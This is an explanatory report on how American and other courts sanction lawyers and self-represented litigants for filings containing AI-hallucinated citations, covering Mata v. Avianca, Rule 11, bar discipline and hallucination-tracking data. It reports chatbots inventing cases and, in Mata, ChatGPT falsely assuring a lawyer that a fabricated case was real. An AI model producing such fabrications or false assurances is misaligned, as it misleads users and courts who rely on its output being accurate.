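# Court Sanctions for AI-Generated Errors: Fault, Strict Responsibility and the Incentive to Check

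## The rules courts use against false citations

Lawyers usually support a point of law by citing an earlier decision. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves in many countries have filed court papers citing decisions that a chatbot made up and nobody checked. False content that an AI system produces and presents as true is commonly called a hallucination. It can be a fabrication, which is a case, quotation or fact that does not exist, or a misrepresentation, which is a real source cited for a point it does not contain. Judges have responded with sanctions, or penalties imposed by a court, such as fines, orders to pay the other side's legal fees, or suspension from practice before that court. In the United States they have mostly relied on rules much older than chatbots, and the first federal case to test those rules on chatbot errors was *Mata v. Avianca*.

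### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives passengers two years to sue, and in January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case as too late. Mata's lawyers needed authority showing that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who had handled the case from the start, could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. The firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of search engine.

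LoDuca filed the result on 1 March 2023. The trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew anything. The judge also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions.

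The lawyers' conduct after filing the brief did them more harm than the brief itself. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written and that LoDuca had never seen in draft. Attached were purported excerpts from all but one of the decisions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real appeals judges as its authors. It began as a claim over a man's death, turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he left this out of the affidavit.

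He first acknowledged ChatGPT a month later, after Castel had issued an order to show cause, which is an order that a person explain why the court should not sanction them. Even then he described the chatbot as a supplement to his research. At the hearing in June he conceded that, apart from one failed attempt on the firm's own service, it had been the research. The lawyers admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. (Alberto Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, a law review article, puts the number at nine, which is how many decisions the judge ordered them to produce.)

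Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, enclosing a copy of his ruling. He thought these sanctions were enough of a deterrent. The lawyers had clean records, their embarrassment was sincere and very public, and Avianca had not asked for its fees. He also dismissed Mata's suit and, as the legal news site Above the Law noted, did not refer the lawyers for discipline on his own motion.

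The penalty required a finding of bad faith, which the judge made separately for each lawyer. LoDuca had signed the March brief without any inquiry, sworn to the April affidavit without knowing whether it was true, and lied about the vacation. The judge based Schwartz's violation on the April affidavit rather than the brief, because poor research in March would have been merely unreasonable. By late April, Schwartz knew enough to suspect that *Varghese* was invented and had avoided finding out. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca questioned the cases or when the court asked for copies.

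### Why a chatbot invents cases

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations have a very regular form (two names, a volume, a page, a court, a year), so a model can produce a convincing citation to a decision that does not exist. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, stress that this process involves no concept of legal truth, and that the danger is greatest on unsettled questions, where the model has little genuine case law to draw on. Schwartz's prompts fit that description. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. When he eventually asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT generated an assurance that it was, by the same process that had generated the case. Restrepo and colleagues also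 argue that the switch from sound analysis to fabrication comes at a calculable point. They derive this from a toy model with one attention head (a component that weighs earlier text, of which real systems have very many) and numerical values that they chose themselves. Their result shows that such a switch is possible, but leaves open whether it happened in Schwartz's case. Their practical warning, that several accurate pages in a row lead readers to stop checking, does not depend on the toy model.

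Checking therefore means going to the source itself, rather than asking the chatbot, to confirm that it exists, that the quotation is right and that it supports the point. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a June disciplinary order, three federal appeals judges on the Ninth Circuit observed that newer models fabricate less but that misrepresentations remain common. They added that misrepresentations may do more damage in the long run because nobody can spot one without reading the cited case closely.

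### A scale of fault

The American rules differ mainly in how blameworthy a person must be before a court can act. Under strict responsibility, the signer answers for a false citation however much care they took. The other three standards require fault, in increasing degrees. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable lawyer would. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Bad faith means knowing or deliberate wrongdoing. It depends on what the person actually believed, so an honest but foolish mistake is not bad faith.

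In practice, the levels of fault on this scale overlap in two places. Courts treat conscious avoidance as knowledge, so someone who is aware of a high probability that a case is fake and deliberately avoids finding out is treated the same as someone who lies. Schwartz was in that position in late April. At the bottom of the scale, negligence and strict responsibility give nearly the same answer for fabricated cases, because a few minutes in a legal database will expose a fake and a lawyer who files one can hardly ever show reasonable care. The two standards can give different answers for misrepresentations, since careful lawyers do disagree about what a decision stands for.

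### Rule 11, on an opponent's motion

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in civil cases in federal trial courts, except those used in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Anyone who signs or files such a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

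The standard is negligence. The committee that drafts the rules adopted it in 1983 to replace a good-faith test that had done little to deter abuse. In the notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the committee explained that it wanted to leave no room for an "empty-head pure-heart" excuse. It also described the signer's responsibility as one the signer cannot delegate, which is why LoDuca could not excuse himself by saying he had trusted a colleague.

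An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the other side with a motion that describes the specific violation, without filing it in court. The opponent may file the motion only if the other side does not withdraw or correct the offending paper within 21 days. The judge then asks whether the inquiry was reasonable. If it was not, the judge may order a penalty paid to the court, training, a reprimand, a referral to the bar or, where deterrence calls for it, payment of the legal fees that the violation directly caused. A sanction may go no further than is needed to deter a repeat by the same person or by others in the same position. The judge cannot order a client who has a lawyer to pay money for the lawyer's unfounded legal arguments.

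Those 21 days are the safe harbour, which the committee added in 1993 to encourage parties to withdraw doubtful claims. Under the 1983 version, parties had been reluctant to do so in case it looked like a confession. But the safe harbour also lets a lawyer caught citing an invented case replace it within three weeks and avoid a sanctions motion, even though the opponent has already spent hours looking for a decision that never existed. For that reason, Rodriguez would abolish the safe harbour for hallucinations.

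The rule is strict, or close to it, for law firms. A firm shares responsibility for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless the circumstances are exceptional, however careful the rest of the firm was. Mata's law firm showed no exceptional circumstances, so it shared responsibility for the $5,000 penalty.

### Rule 11, on the court's own initiative

A judge who finds a fake citation can act without a motion by issuing an order to show cause, and rules after the lawyer responds. This route has no safe harbour, though the committee told judges to give weight to a prompt correction when deciding what, if anything, to impose. Any monetary penalty goes to the court, never to the opponent, and the judge can impose one only if the order to show cause came before the parties settled or dropped the claims.

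The committee also remarked that judges would ordinarily issue such orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Because of that comparison, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires a finding of subjective bad faith before a judge sanctions anyone on the court's own initiative. Not all other federal appeals courts agree. Much of Castel's opinion therefore concerns what the two lawyers knew and when. In New York's federal courts, the same unread brief is judged under a negligence standard if the opponent complains and waits 21 days, but under a bad-faith standard if the judge notices first. Rodriguez wants to remove that difference as well.

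Castel closed some of the gap by reasoning that, although an inadequate inquiry may be only negligent, LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry when he knew that Schwartz was out of his depth in federal law. Read broadly, this reasoning would cover most people who paste a chatbot's citations into a brief and file it, but on a narrower reading it depends on what LoDuca knew about Schwartz.

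### Section 1927 and inherent power

Federal judges have two other tools that do not depend on Rule 11. The first, Section 1927 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Counsel's liability for excessive costs*), lets a court charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs, expenses and fees caused by multiplying the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". An opponent can ask for this, or the judge can raise it, as Castel did. According to Kevin Kifer, courts disagree about whether the statute requires bad faith or only recklessness, and whether it reaches law firms or only individual lawyers. The statute is a poor fit for false citations. Castel declined to use it because the fake cases, though harmful in several ways, had not caused delay.

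Inherent power is the authority that courts hold simply by being courts. The leading case is *Chambers v. NASCO*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. As the New York City Bar Association (2023) summarises it, a judge may shift legal fees onto a party who wilfully disobeys an order or who acts in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly or oppressively. Inherent power is therefore among the rules that require the most fault, along with court-initiated Rule 11 sanctions in New York. Castel named it as an alternative ground for his penalty. A judge using it can order the offender to pay an opponent's fees without any motion or safe harbour, and can sanction conduct that falls outside Rule 11. The Supreme Court advised judges to prefer the written rules where those are adequate.

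### On appeal: Rules 38 and 46

Rule 11 applies only in trial courts, and appeals have their own rules. Under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a court that finds an appeal frivolous may award damages and up to double costs to the side defending against it. Either that side or the court may start the process. The test is objective, so nobody has to prove bad faith. But the whole appeal has to be hopeless, so a single invented case in an otherwise respectable brief is not enough.

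*LNU v. Blanche* shows how wide that gap can be, since the clients won. Their lawyers' opening brief, in an asylum case, cited two nonexistent decisions and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not flag any of it. The court granted the petition, then turned to the lawyers' conduct under Rule 46, which lets an appeals court discipline members of its bar. The court may start that process itself, but before imposing discipline it must give the lawyer notice, a chance to respond and, if requested, a hearing. The grounds are conduct unbecoming a member of the bar or breach of a court rule, and neither has a fixed state-of-mind requirement. Under its local version of the rule, the Ninth Circuit can impose anything from counselling or a fine to disbarment.

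The Ninth Circuit panel began with a breach that requires no fault. Appellate briefs must support their contentions with citations to authority, and a citation to a nonexistent case does not count, whoever or whatever wrote it. Unlicensed law graduates had drafted the firm's legal arguments, the firm had banned AI, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases, but none of this excused signing the brief. The penalty was severe because the judges found that the lawyers had made false statements knowingly or recklessly. The lawyers had called the fakes typographical errors, offered replacement cases that did not support the same points, and repeatedly denied at oral argument that AI was involved before conceding that it might have been. The judges fined them and suspended them from practice before the court for six months.

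### Conduct rules and ABA Formal Opinion 512

Besides following court rules, lawyers must follow rules of professional conduct, which each state adopts for its own lawyers, usually based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The state body that licenses lawyers usually enforces these rules, acting on a complaint from a client, an opponent or a judge. This is called bar discipline, and its sanctions range from a reprimand to loss of the licence. Courts can also apply the conduct rules directly, as the Ninth Circuit panel did with California's.

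These rules require different levels of fault. The duty of competence requires the skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work, which is a negligence standard. Partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that juniors and assistants comply, so a partner can breach this duty over a brief they never saw. A lawyer breaches the duty of candour toward the court only by knowingly making a false statement or failing to correct one after finding out. Restrepo and colleagues draw the line where *Mata* suggests: an undetected fake is a failure of competence and diligence, and it becomes a failure of candour once the lawyer learns the truth, or has strong notice of it, and carries on. The Ninth Circuit judges added that a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a filing must tell the court and the opponent at once and disclose where the error came from.

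In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is not binding, but state regulators and judges pay attention to it. The committee concluded that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do, and that how much they must independently verify the output depends on the tool and the task. For court filings, however, the committee concluded that lawyers must review the output, including citations, and correct any errors before submitting it.

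Opinion 512 and similar guidance from state bars have also made ignorance a weaker excuse. In 2023 Schwartz could say, with some plausibility, at least about the day he filed, that he had no idea ChatGPT could make up a case. A lawyer who says so now admits to not having read the profession's own guidance. Filing the same unread brief has therefore moved from carelessness towards recklessness, although no rule has been amended. Some judges still want an explicit rule. Patricia Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, asked the federal rules committee in May to consider an addition to Rule 11 for generative AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reported in November that the Tenth Circuit has started to require human review of filings that use it.

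The standard a court uses to sanction false citations affects whether lawyers check their citations before filing and whether they admit mistakes afterward. If courts punish every false citation, lawyers have a strong reason to read every case before filing, but also a strong reason to blame someone else if a false one gets through. If courts punish only bad faith, lawyers can admit a mistake at little risk, but they can also leave the cases unread and claim they acted in good faith. Judges, bar regulators and scholars have debated since *Mata* which standard encourages lawyers to check citations and which encourages them to conceal mistakes.

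## The record since 2023: fines, fee awards and bar discipline

More than two thousand court decisions now bear on that debate. Most of what is known about them comes from one public list, the AI Hallucination Cases database. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. It held 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, when the ABA Journal profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

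### How Charlotin compiles the list

Charlotin finds decisions through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use, which he describes as a judgment call. For each entry he records the court, the date, the kind of party, the errors, the outcome and any sum of money. He also records the AI tool, though courts seldom identify one.

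Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. By its count, American entries involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Charlotin began collecting decisions in April 2025 and had to search backwards for older ones, which may explain some of that year's jump.

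Legal publishers' counts are similar to Charlotin's American count. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American research services, put a warning label on any decision that discusses a suspected hallucination. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 797 labelled decisions on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, when Charlotin had 1,058 American entries. About two thirds of Charlotin's entries came from federal courts, whose opinions are easier to search than those of most state trial courts.

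The pace slowed during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 decisions for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and, by late November, 117 for the fourth. The most recent figures will probably rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, doubts that newer models have solved the problem, and cites a test in which citation errors did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Demir also counted the kinds of error on the list in October and found that in 933 of 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. That fits the Ninth Circuit judges' remark that misrepresentations remain common.

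### Why the list gives no error rate

Many entries are warnings. Of the 50 dated between 9 and 23 January 2026, 21 record a warning and nine record no outcome. Only three give a sum of money: $7,000, $500 and 3,000 Israeli shekels. The rest are struck filings, dismissals, bar referrals and unresolved orders to show cause. In one of them, *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge blamed the false citation on the research service Bloomberg Law and refused to sanction anyone, finding neither recklessness nor bad faith. The total therefore overstates the number of sanctioned lawyers, because many entries record no sanction and most of the people listed are not lawyers.

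A rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI. Nobody has that number, because most courts do not ask and an accurate AI-assisted brief looks like any other brief. AI use is clearly common. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm between academic years) used AI on the job.

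*The New Pro Se* (2026) used software to flag complaints that look AI-written in a sample of 12,451 filed by people without lawyers. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT's release. People who draft with AI seem to cite about 50% more law in the same number of words, which gives them more chances to cite something false. The study does not measure how many of the citations were false.

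The numerator is incomplete too. The UNC librarian who compared the counts noted that the public sees only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. A lawyer who replaces a fake case during Rule 11's 21-day safe harbour may never appear on the list, because the judge may never write about it.

Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The federal caseload supports this view for detected errors. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that 89 federal districts received about 247,000 civil cases from people other than prisoners in fiscal year 2025. All 1,492 American entries equal about 0.6% of that year's total, even though they span nearly four years and include state courts. These figures don't include undetected errors, which could be far more numerous.

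### Fines

When courts make lawyers pay, the amounts are usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. The median was $3,000, less than the $5,000 Castel imposed in *Mata*, and 69 of the 158 reached $5,000 or more. These figures mix fines with fee awards, so the median for fines alone is probably lower.

Rodriguez examined a narrower set of 50 federal cases, decided between *Mata* and November 2025, in which AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings raised a Rule 11 question. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. In at least 44 of the 50 cases the judge started the process, nearly always with an order to show cause. This helps explain the small fines, since a judge who acts under Rule 11 without a motion from the opponent cannot award the opponent's fees. The safe harbour therefore had little direct effect on the cases that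 judges decided, and any effect it had was on cases that never reached a decision.

Of the 26 sanction orders that Rodriguez lists through August 2025, 19 included a fine and five included legal fees. Judges often add penalties that take up the lawyer's time or embarrass them. In *Hodges v. Meridian Waste*, one of Charlotin's January entries, a Florida federal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience. Several courts have told lawyers to send the sanctions order to their clients.

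When several lawyers signed or worked on a brief, the court may divide the penalty by responsibility. In a Kansas patent case described in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), the judge fined the lawyer who had accepted responsibility $5,000 and revoked his admission to the court. Two lawyers from another firm paid $3,000 each, and one of them had to file a certificate describing the firm's procedures for avoiding a repeat. Judges almost everywhere set these sums case by case, though Oregon's appeals court has set a fine for each false citation.

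### Fee awards

Fee awards can be ten or twenty times larger than the typical fine, because courts base them on the hours other people spent dealing with the false citations.

James Martin Paul, a Florida lawyer, and his paralegal used ChatGPT to draft papers in eight related lawsuits, several of them for ByoPlanet. On 25 April 2025 one of the defendants told the court that Paul's citations were wrong. Paul then filed seven more papers containing invented material. In one he argued that courts do not dismiss claims over citation errors, and cited a case that does not exist. In another, his response to an order to show cause about fake citations, he attributed invented quotations to two real cases. He told the judge that he had last used AI in mid-May, but the dates of his filings were inconsistent with that.

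The judge's order, which appears in FindLaw's *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson*, relied on Rule 11, Section 1927, the court's inherent power and the local rules. He dismissed the four suits, leaving the clients free to file again, because Paul could not assure him that the factual allegations were real. He also ordered Paul to pay the defendants' lawyers for all the time they had spent responding to papers with invented material, and to attach the order to any new case he filed in that court for two years. The judge doubted that the defendants were owed everything they claimed, since they would have done some of the work anyway and a paralegal or junior lawyer could have done some of the rest. NexLaw's *The $86,000 AI Sanction* (2026), an explainer from a legal software company, puts the final total at nearly $86,000. According to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht*,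 two defendants complained in November 2025 that Paul had missed a 90-day deadline to pay $36,663 of that total.

Franklin Hollis Eaton, Jr. represented the plaintiffs in an Alabama dispute with a motorcoach resort. In July 2025, after a trial that took him about 12 days instead of the two he had estimated, he filed a brief with nonexistent cases, false quotations and misdescribed decisions. The judge issued two orders to show cause. Eaton responded several times but never corrected all the errors, and he came to the first hearing unprepared. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyers and paralegals claimed 218.9 hours for dealing with the misstatements, at rates from $110 to $359. The judge awarded the full $55,597, noting that the court had spent a similar amount of time. The award covers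 only the defendant's costs of dealing with the false law, not the court's time, the trial delays or Eaton's other failings.

Other awards fall between these and the ordinary fine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama imposed $47,000 in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, finding that the lawyer had repeatedly and intentionally misled the court. Its *Over $24K in Sanctions for Alleged AI Hallucinations in Case Against FIFA* (2025) reports that at least 55 defective citations in a Puerto Rico case against FIFA and others cost the plaintiffs' side more than $24,000, though that side denied using generative AI. The largest American figure for lawyers in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

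A lawyer who cites two invented cases and is caught at once should expect a fine in the low thousands, or only a warning. Courts have imposed five-figure sums mostly on lawyers who filed dozens of false citations or prolonged the matter, and several did both. A judge can award an opponent's legal fees only if the opponent has incurred them, so the same brief may cost its author far less if the judge spots the problem early and the other side does little work.

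### Which lawyers appear on the list

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out what kinds of lawyers appear in it. She started with a download from 9 October 2025, covering American orders since *Mata*. She kept the entries involving lawyers, paralegals and federal defenders and removed a duplicate and two mislabelled cases, which left 114. She then read the orders, identified the lawyers responsible, looked them up in court records where necessary, and estimated firm sizes from websites and directories. Where a lawyer had no website, she sometimes had to guess that the practice was solo.

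The 114 cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Of these, 65 were solo practitioners and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than a thousand lawyers. The offending lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 were bankruptcy, family, tax and similar matters that do not divide that way. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and one of them, the family-court lawyer William Panichi, was criticized in four cases within 30 days.

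The study cannot show whether small firms are more careless than others, because it has no figure for how many briefs they file or how many they draft with AI. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill most of the list even if every lawyer made mistakes at the same rate. The data do not show whether 90% is more than their share of court work. There are still good reasons to expect some real difference. A solo lawyer has no colleague to read the brief and may not be able to afford full access to a legal database, which is roughly why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT in *Mata*. Pfefferkorn also stresses heavy caseloads and thin support staff. The tilt towards plaintiffs may partly reflect the high number of small firms on the list, if those firms do a larger share of plaintiffs' work.

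### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants account for more of the American entries than lawyers do. In October 2026 Vaquill counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. Pfefferkorn's download a year earlier had 160 and 114, so the self-represented share has stayed at about 60% while the list has grown more than fivefold.

That is much higher than their share of federal litigation. In the 89 districts that *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* covers, about 17% of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal 2025 had a party without a lawyer. The comparison is rough because the database also includes state courts, where many more people represent themselves. In those 89 districts, cases with a self-represented party rose 62% from 2019 to 2025, while cases with lawyers on every side fell slightly.

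*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives the usual explanation. People without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases, and many do not know that a chatbot can make up a case. They are also the people whom courts expect AI to help most. Judges tend to treat them more gently. In Charlotin's fifty January entries, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning and nothing more, compared with four of the 21 lawyers. (A fifth lawyer received a warning and an order to hire local counsel.)

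Judges are lenient only up to a point. In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel, who was defending himself against a tax-services firm, that he must verify his citations. He filed more false ones, and in December she ordered him to pay $2,900, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) reports. Another Michigan judge faced plaintiffs too poor to pay the filing fee, for whom a fine might be pointless, and ordered them to state what they spent on AI each month. One had a ChatGPT subscription at about $20, which she took as evidence that he could pay something, as the blog's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reports.

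Bar discipline, of course, cannot reach any of these people, since they have no licence to lose.

### Bar discipline

A suspension by one court, like the Ninth Circuit's in *LNU v. Blanche*, leaves the lawyer free to practise elsewhere. The state decides whether to suspend the licence itself.

On 22 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Colorado's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day for Zachariah Crabill in *People v. Crabill*. He had to serve 90 days, and would serve the remainder only if he broke the terms of a two-year probation. According to Vaquill's summary of the order, the penalty was severe because Crabill found out before a hearing that the cases he had cited were bad, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern.

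Few findings since then seem to have gone that far. Charlotin marks 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, about one in five, as involving a professional sanction. Licence suspensions are probably a small share of these, because the most common professional consequence in the orders is a referral, in which the judge sends the ruling to the bar and leaves any discipline to the regulator. Nine of the first 26 sanction orders on Rodriguez's list include a referral or a notice to the state bar. Two of the 21 lawyers in Charlotin's January entries were referred or reported in this way.

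A referral begins a second case. The regulator makes its own inquiries, the lawyer has a right to respond, and in most states the file stays confidential at least until formal charges. Eaton filed his false brief in July 2025, and the judge did not rule until the end of March 2026. The order then went to the Alabama State Bar, with the judge's recommendation that it find Eaton incompetent to practise law. The judge in *ByoPlanet* moved faster, referring Paul to the Florida Bar within three months of the defendant's first complaint, but the disciplinary process began only then. The low number of licence actions therefore reflects delay as well as leniency. More than half of the American lawyer entries date from 2026, and many of the referrals among them may still be open.

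The federal courts' own rules can add another step. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay their opponents' fees and sent the ruling to its chief judge to consider discipline. The panel said it could have gone much further, but that only the chief judge can suspend or disbar a lawyer there (reprinted in Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Some lawyers leave practice before they are suspended or disbarred. Pfefferkorn noted that Panichi was reportedly winding down his practice and giving up his licence after his four cases in a month.

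### Britain, Canada and Australia

About two thirds of Charlotin's entries come from the United States, but he attributes his strong American coverage to the accessibility of US court records, so the totals are weak evidence of which countries' lawyers are more careful.

The barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred cases in October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's narrower search of judgments published in England and Wales in 2026 found at least 25 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of these cases. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In a criminal case, the false material was evidence. A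 police officer had Microsoft's Copilot rewrite a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother as a statement designed to make the reader weep and obtain the highest sentence. The officer was removed from frontline duties, but the defendant's four-year sentence stood.

English judges have powers similar to those of American judges, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings. The High Court set out these powers in 2025 in *Ayinde v. Haringey*. When people represent themselves, tribunals often just disregard the false material. In January 2026 a British tax tribunal found four invented cases in a taxpayer's argument, and an Australian tribunal found four in another tax dispute. Charlotin records no penalty for either.

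Canadian courts have tended to respond with costs awards. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 family case, a British Columbia judge made a lawyer who had cited two invented decisions pay personally for the extra work this caused. The judge refused the other side's request for a heavier, punitive award because the lawyer had not meant to deceive.

An Australian case is one of the clearer examples of a regulator restricting a lawyer's licence without suspending it. In July 2024 a solicitor in Victoria gave a family-court judge a list of cases that legal software had invented. The judge referred him to the state regulator despite his apology. In August 2025 the regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money and required him to work under supervision for two years.

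## The case for holding the signer responsible whatever the cause

The regulator restricted the Australian solicitor's licence even though his software had made up the cases on his list. Many judges would approve of that result. They hold that a lawyer who signs a court paper is responsible for every authority in it, whether a false one came from a chatbot, a colleague or the lawyer's own imagination. Few of them call this strict responsibility, and most of the rules they apply require only reasonable care, but they are strict about which excuses they accept.

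### A duty the signer cannot pass on

This principle predates chatbots. In the 1980s, Rule 11 required judges to sanction "the person who signed" a baseless paper. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this meant the lawyer, not the lawyer's firm. *Supreme Court Review* (1990), a commentary on that term's decisions, summarizes the holding as making the individual signer, rather than the partners, personally responsible for complying with the rule. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a client who signs a paper also bears a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for it.

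Firms now normally share responsibility for a violation, as the judge in *Twist it Up v. Annie International* noted, but the lawyer who signed remains responsible.

A practical reason for the rule is that several people usually work on a brief. The false citation may have come from a trainee without a licence or from a chatbot, which a court cannot suspend. If signers could excuse themselves by saying they trusted whoever drafted the brief, the court might have nobody to hold responsible. The signer has a licence, has appeared before the court, and chose to sign.

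### From colleagues to machines

In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit judges applied the same reasoning to AI. They said they were not punishing anyone for using it. Their court's rules do not regulate how a lawyer produces a brief, and an advisory committee note from December 2025 confirms that a lawyer may write it alone, delegate part of it or use generative AI. But whoever signs the brief attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy. A lawyer who submits a false citation therefore breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", however the citation got into the draft, and the attestation is just as false if the lawyer made up the case without AI.

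This defeated most of the lawyers' defenses. The signer had not known that his staff used AI, and he had left the cite-checking to them. The judges answered that his attestation was "not conditional on the tools" his staff might have used. The lawyers also argued that the false citations supported minor points nobody disputed. The judges thought useless citations only distract the court and perhaps inflate the client's bill. One of the misattributed quotations did appear in a different, real case, but in the judges' view this showed only that the signer could have cited it correctly.

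The one exception was the duty of candour, which requires a lawyer to disclose where an error came from.

### Trusted tools

Some lawyers who would never rely on a public chatbot expect more of a product sold by a legal publisher. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer who had never been disciplined in 40 years, represented John Farris at public expense in a drug case and appealed his sentence. One of Howe's staff uploaded the trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI program, to produce a first draft of the brief, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The appeal judges grew suspicious when they saw the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

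Howe's brief in *United States v. Farris* (2026) contained three false quotations and misstated what two decisions had held. Howe described one of them as reversing an increase in a defendant's sentence when the court had upheld it. The Sixth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The problem citations all referred to real authorities, and the judges thanked Howe for his prompt and candid reply, but they still refused him payment for the appeal, replaced him as Farris's lawyer, and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge and the Kentucky bar.

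The Ninth Circuit judges cited a study in which legal publishers' tools, from Westlaw and Lexis, hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers to test questions in 2024. The judges added that the rates may have fallen since.

In *Flowz Digital LLC v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), a federal case in California, the lawyer said an AI tool had helped him find authorities and organise his arguments early in drafting. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld could not find one of the cited cases, and two others seemed to have little to do with the points they were cited for. His order to show cause did not name the tool. He asked whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry and why he had ignored a standing order to disclose AI use. The lawyer had to pay $3,500.

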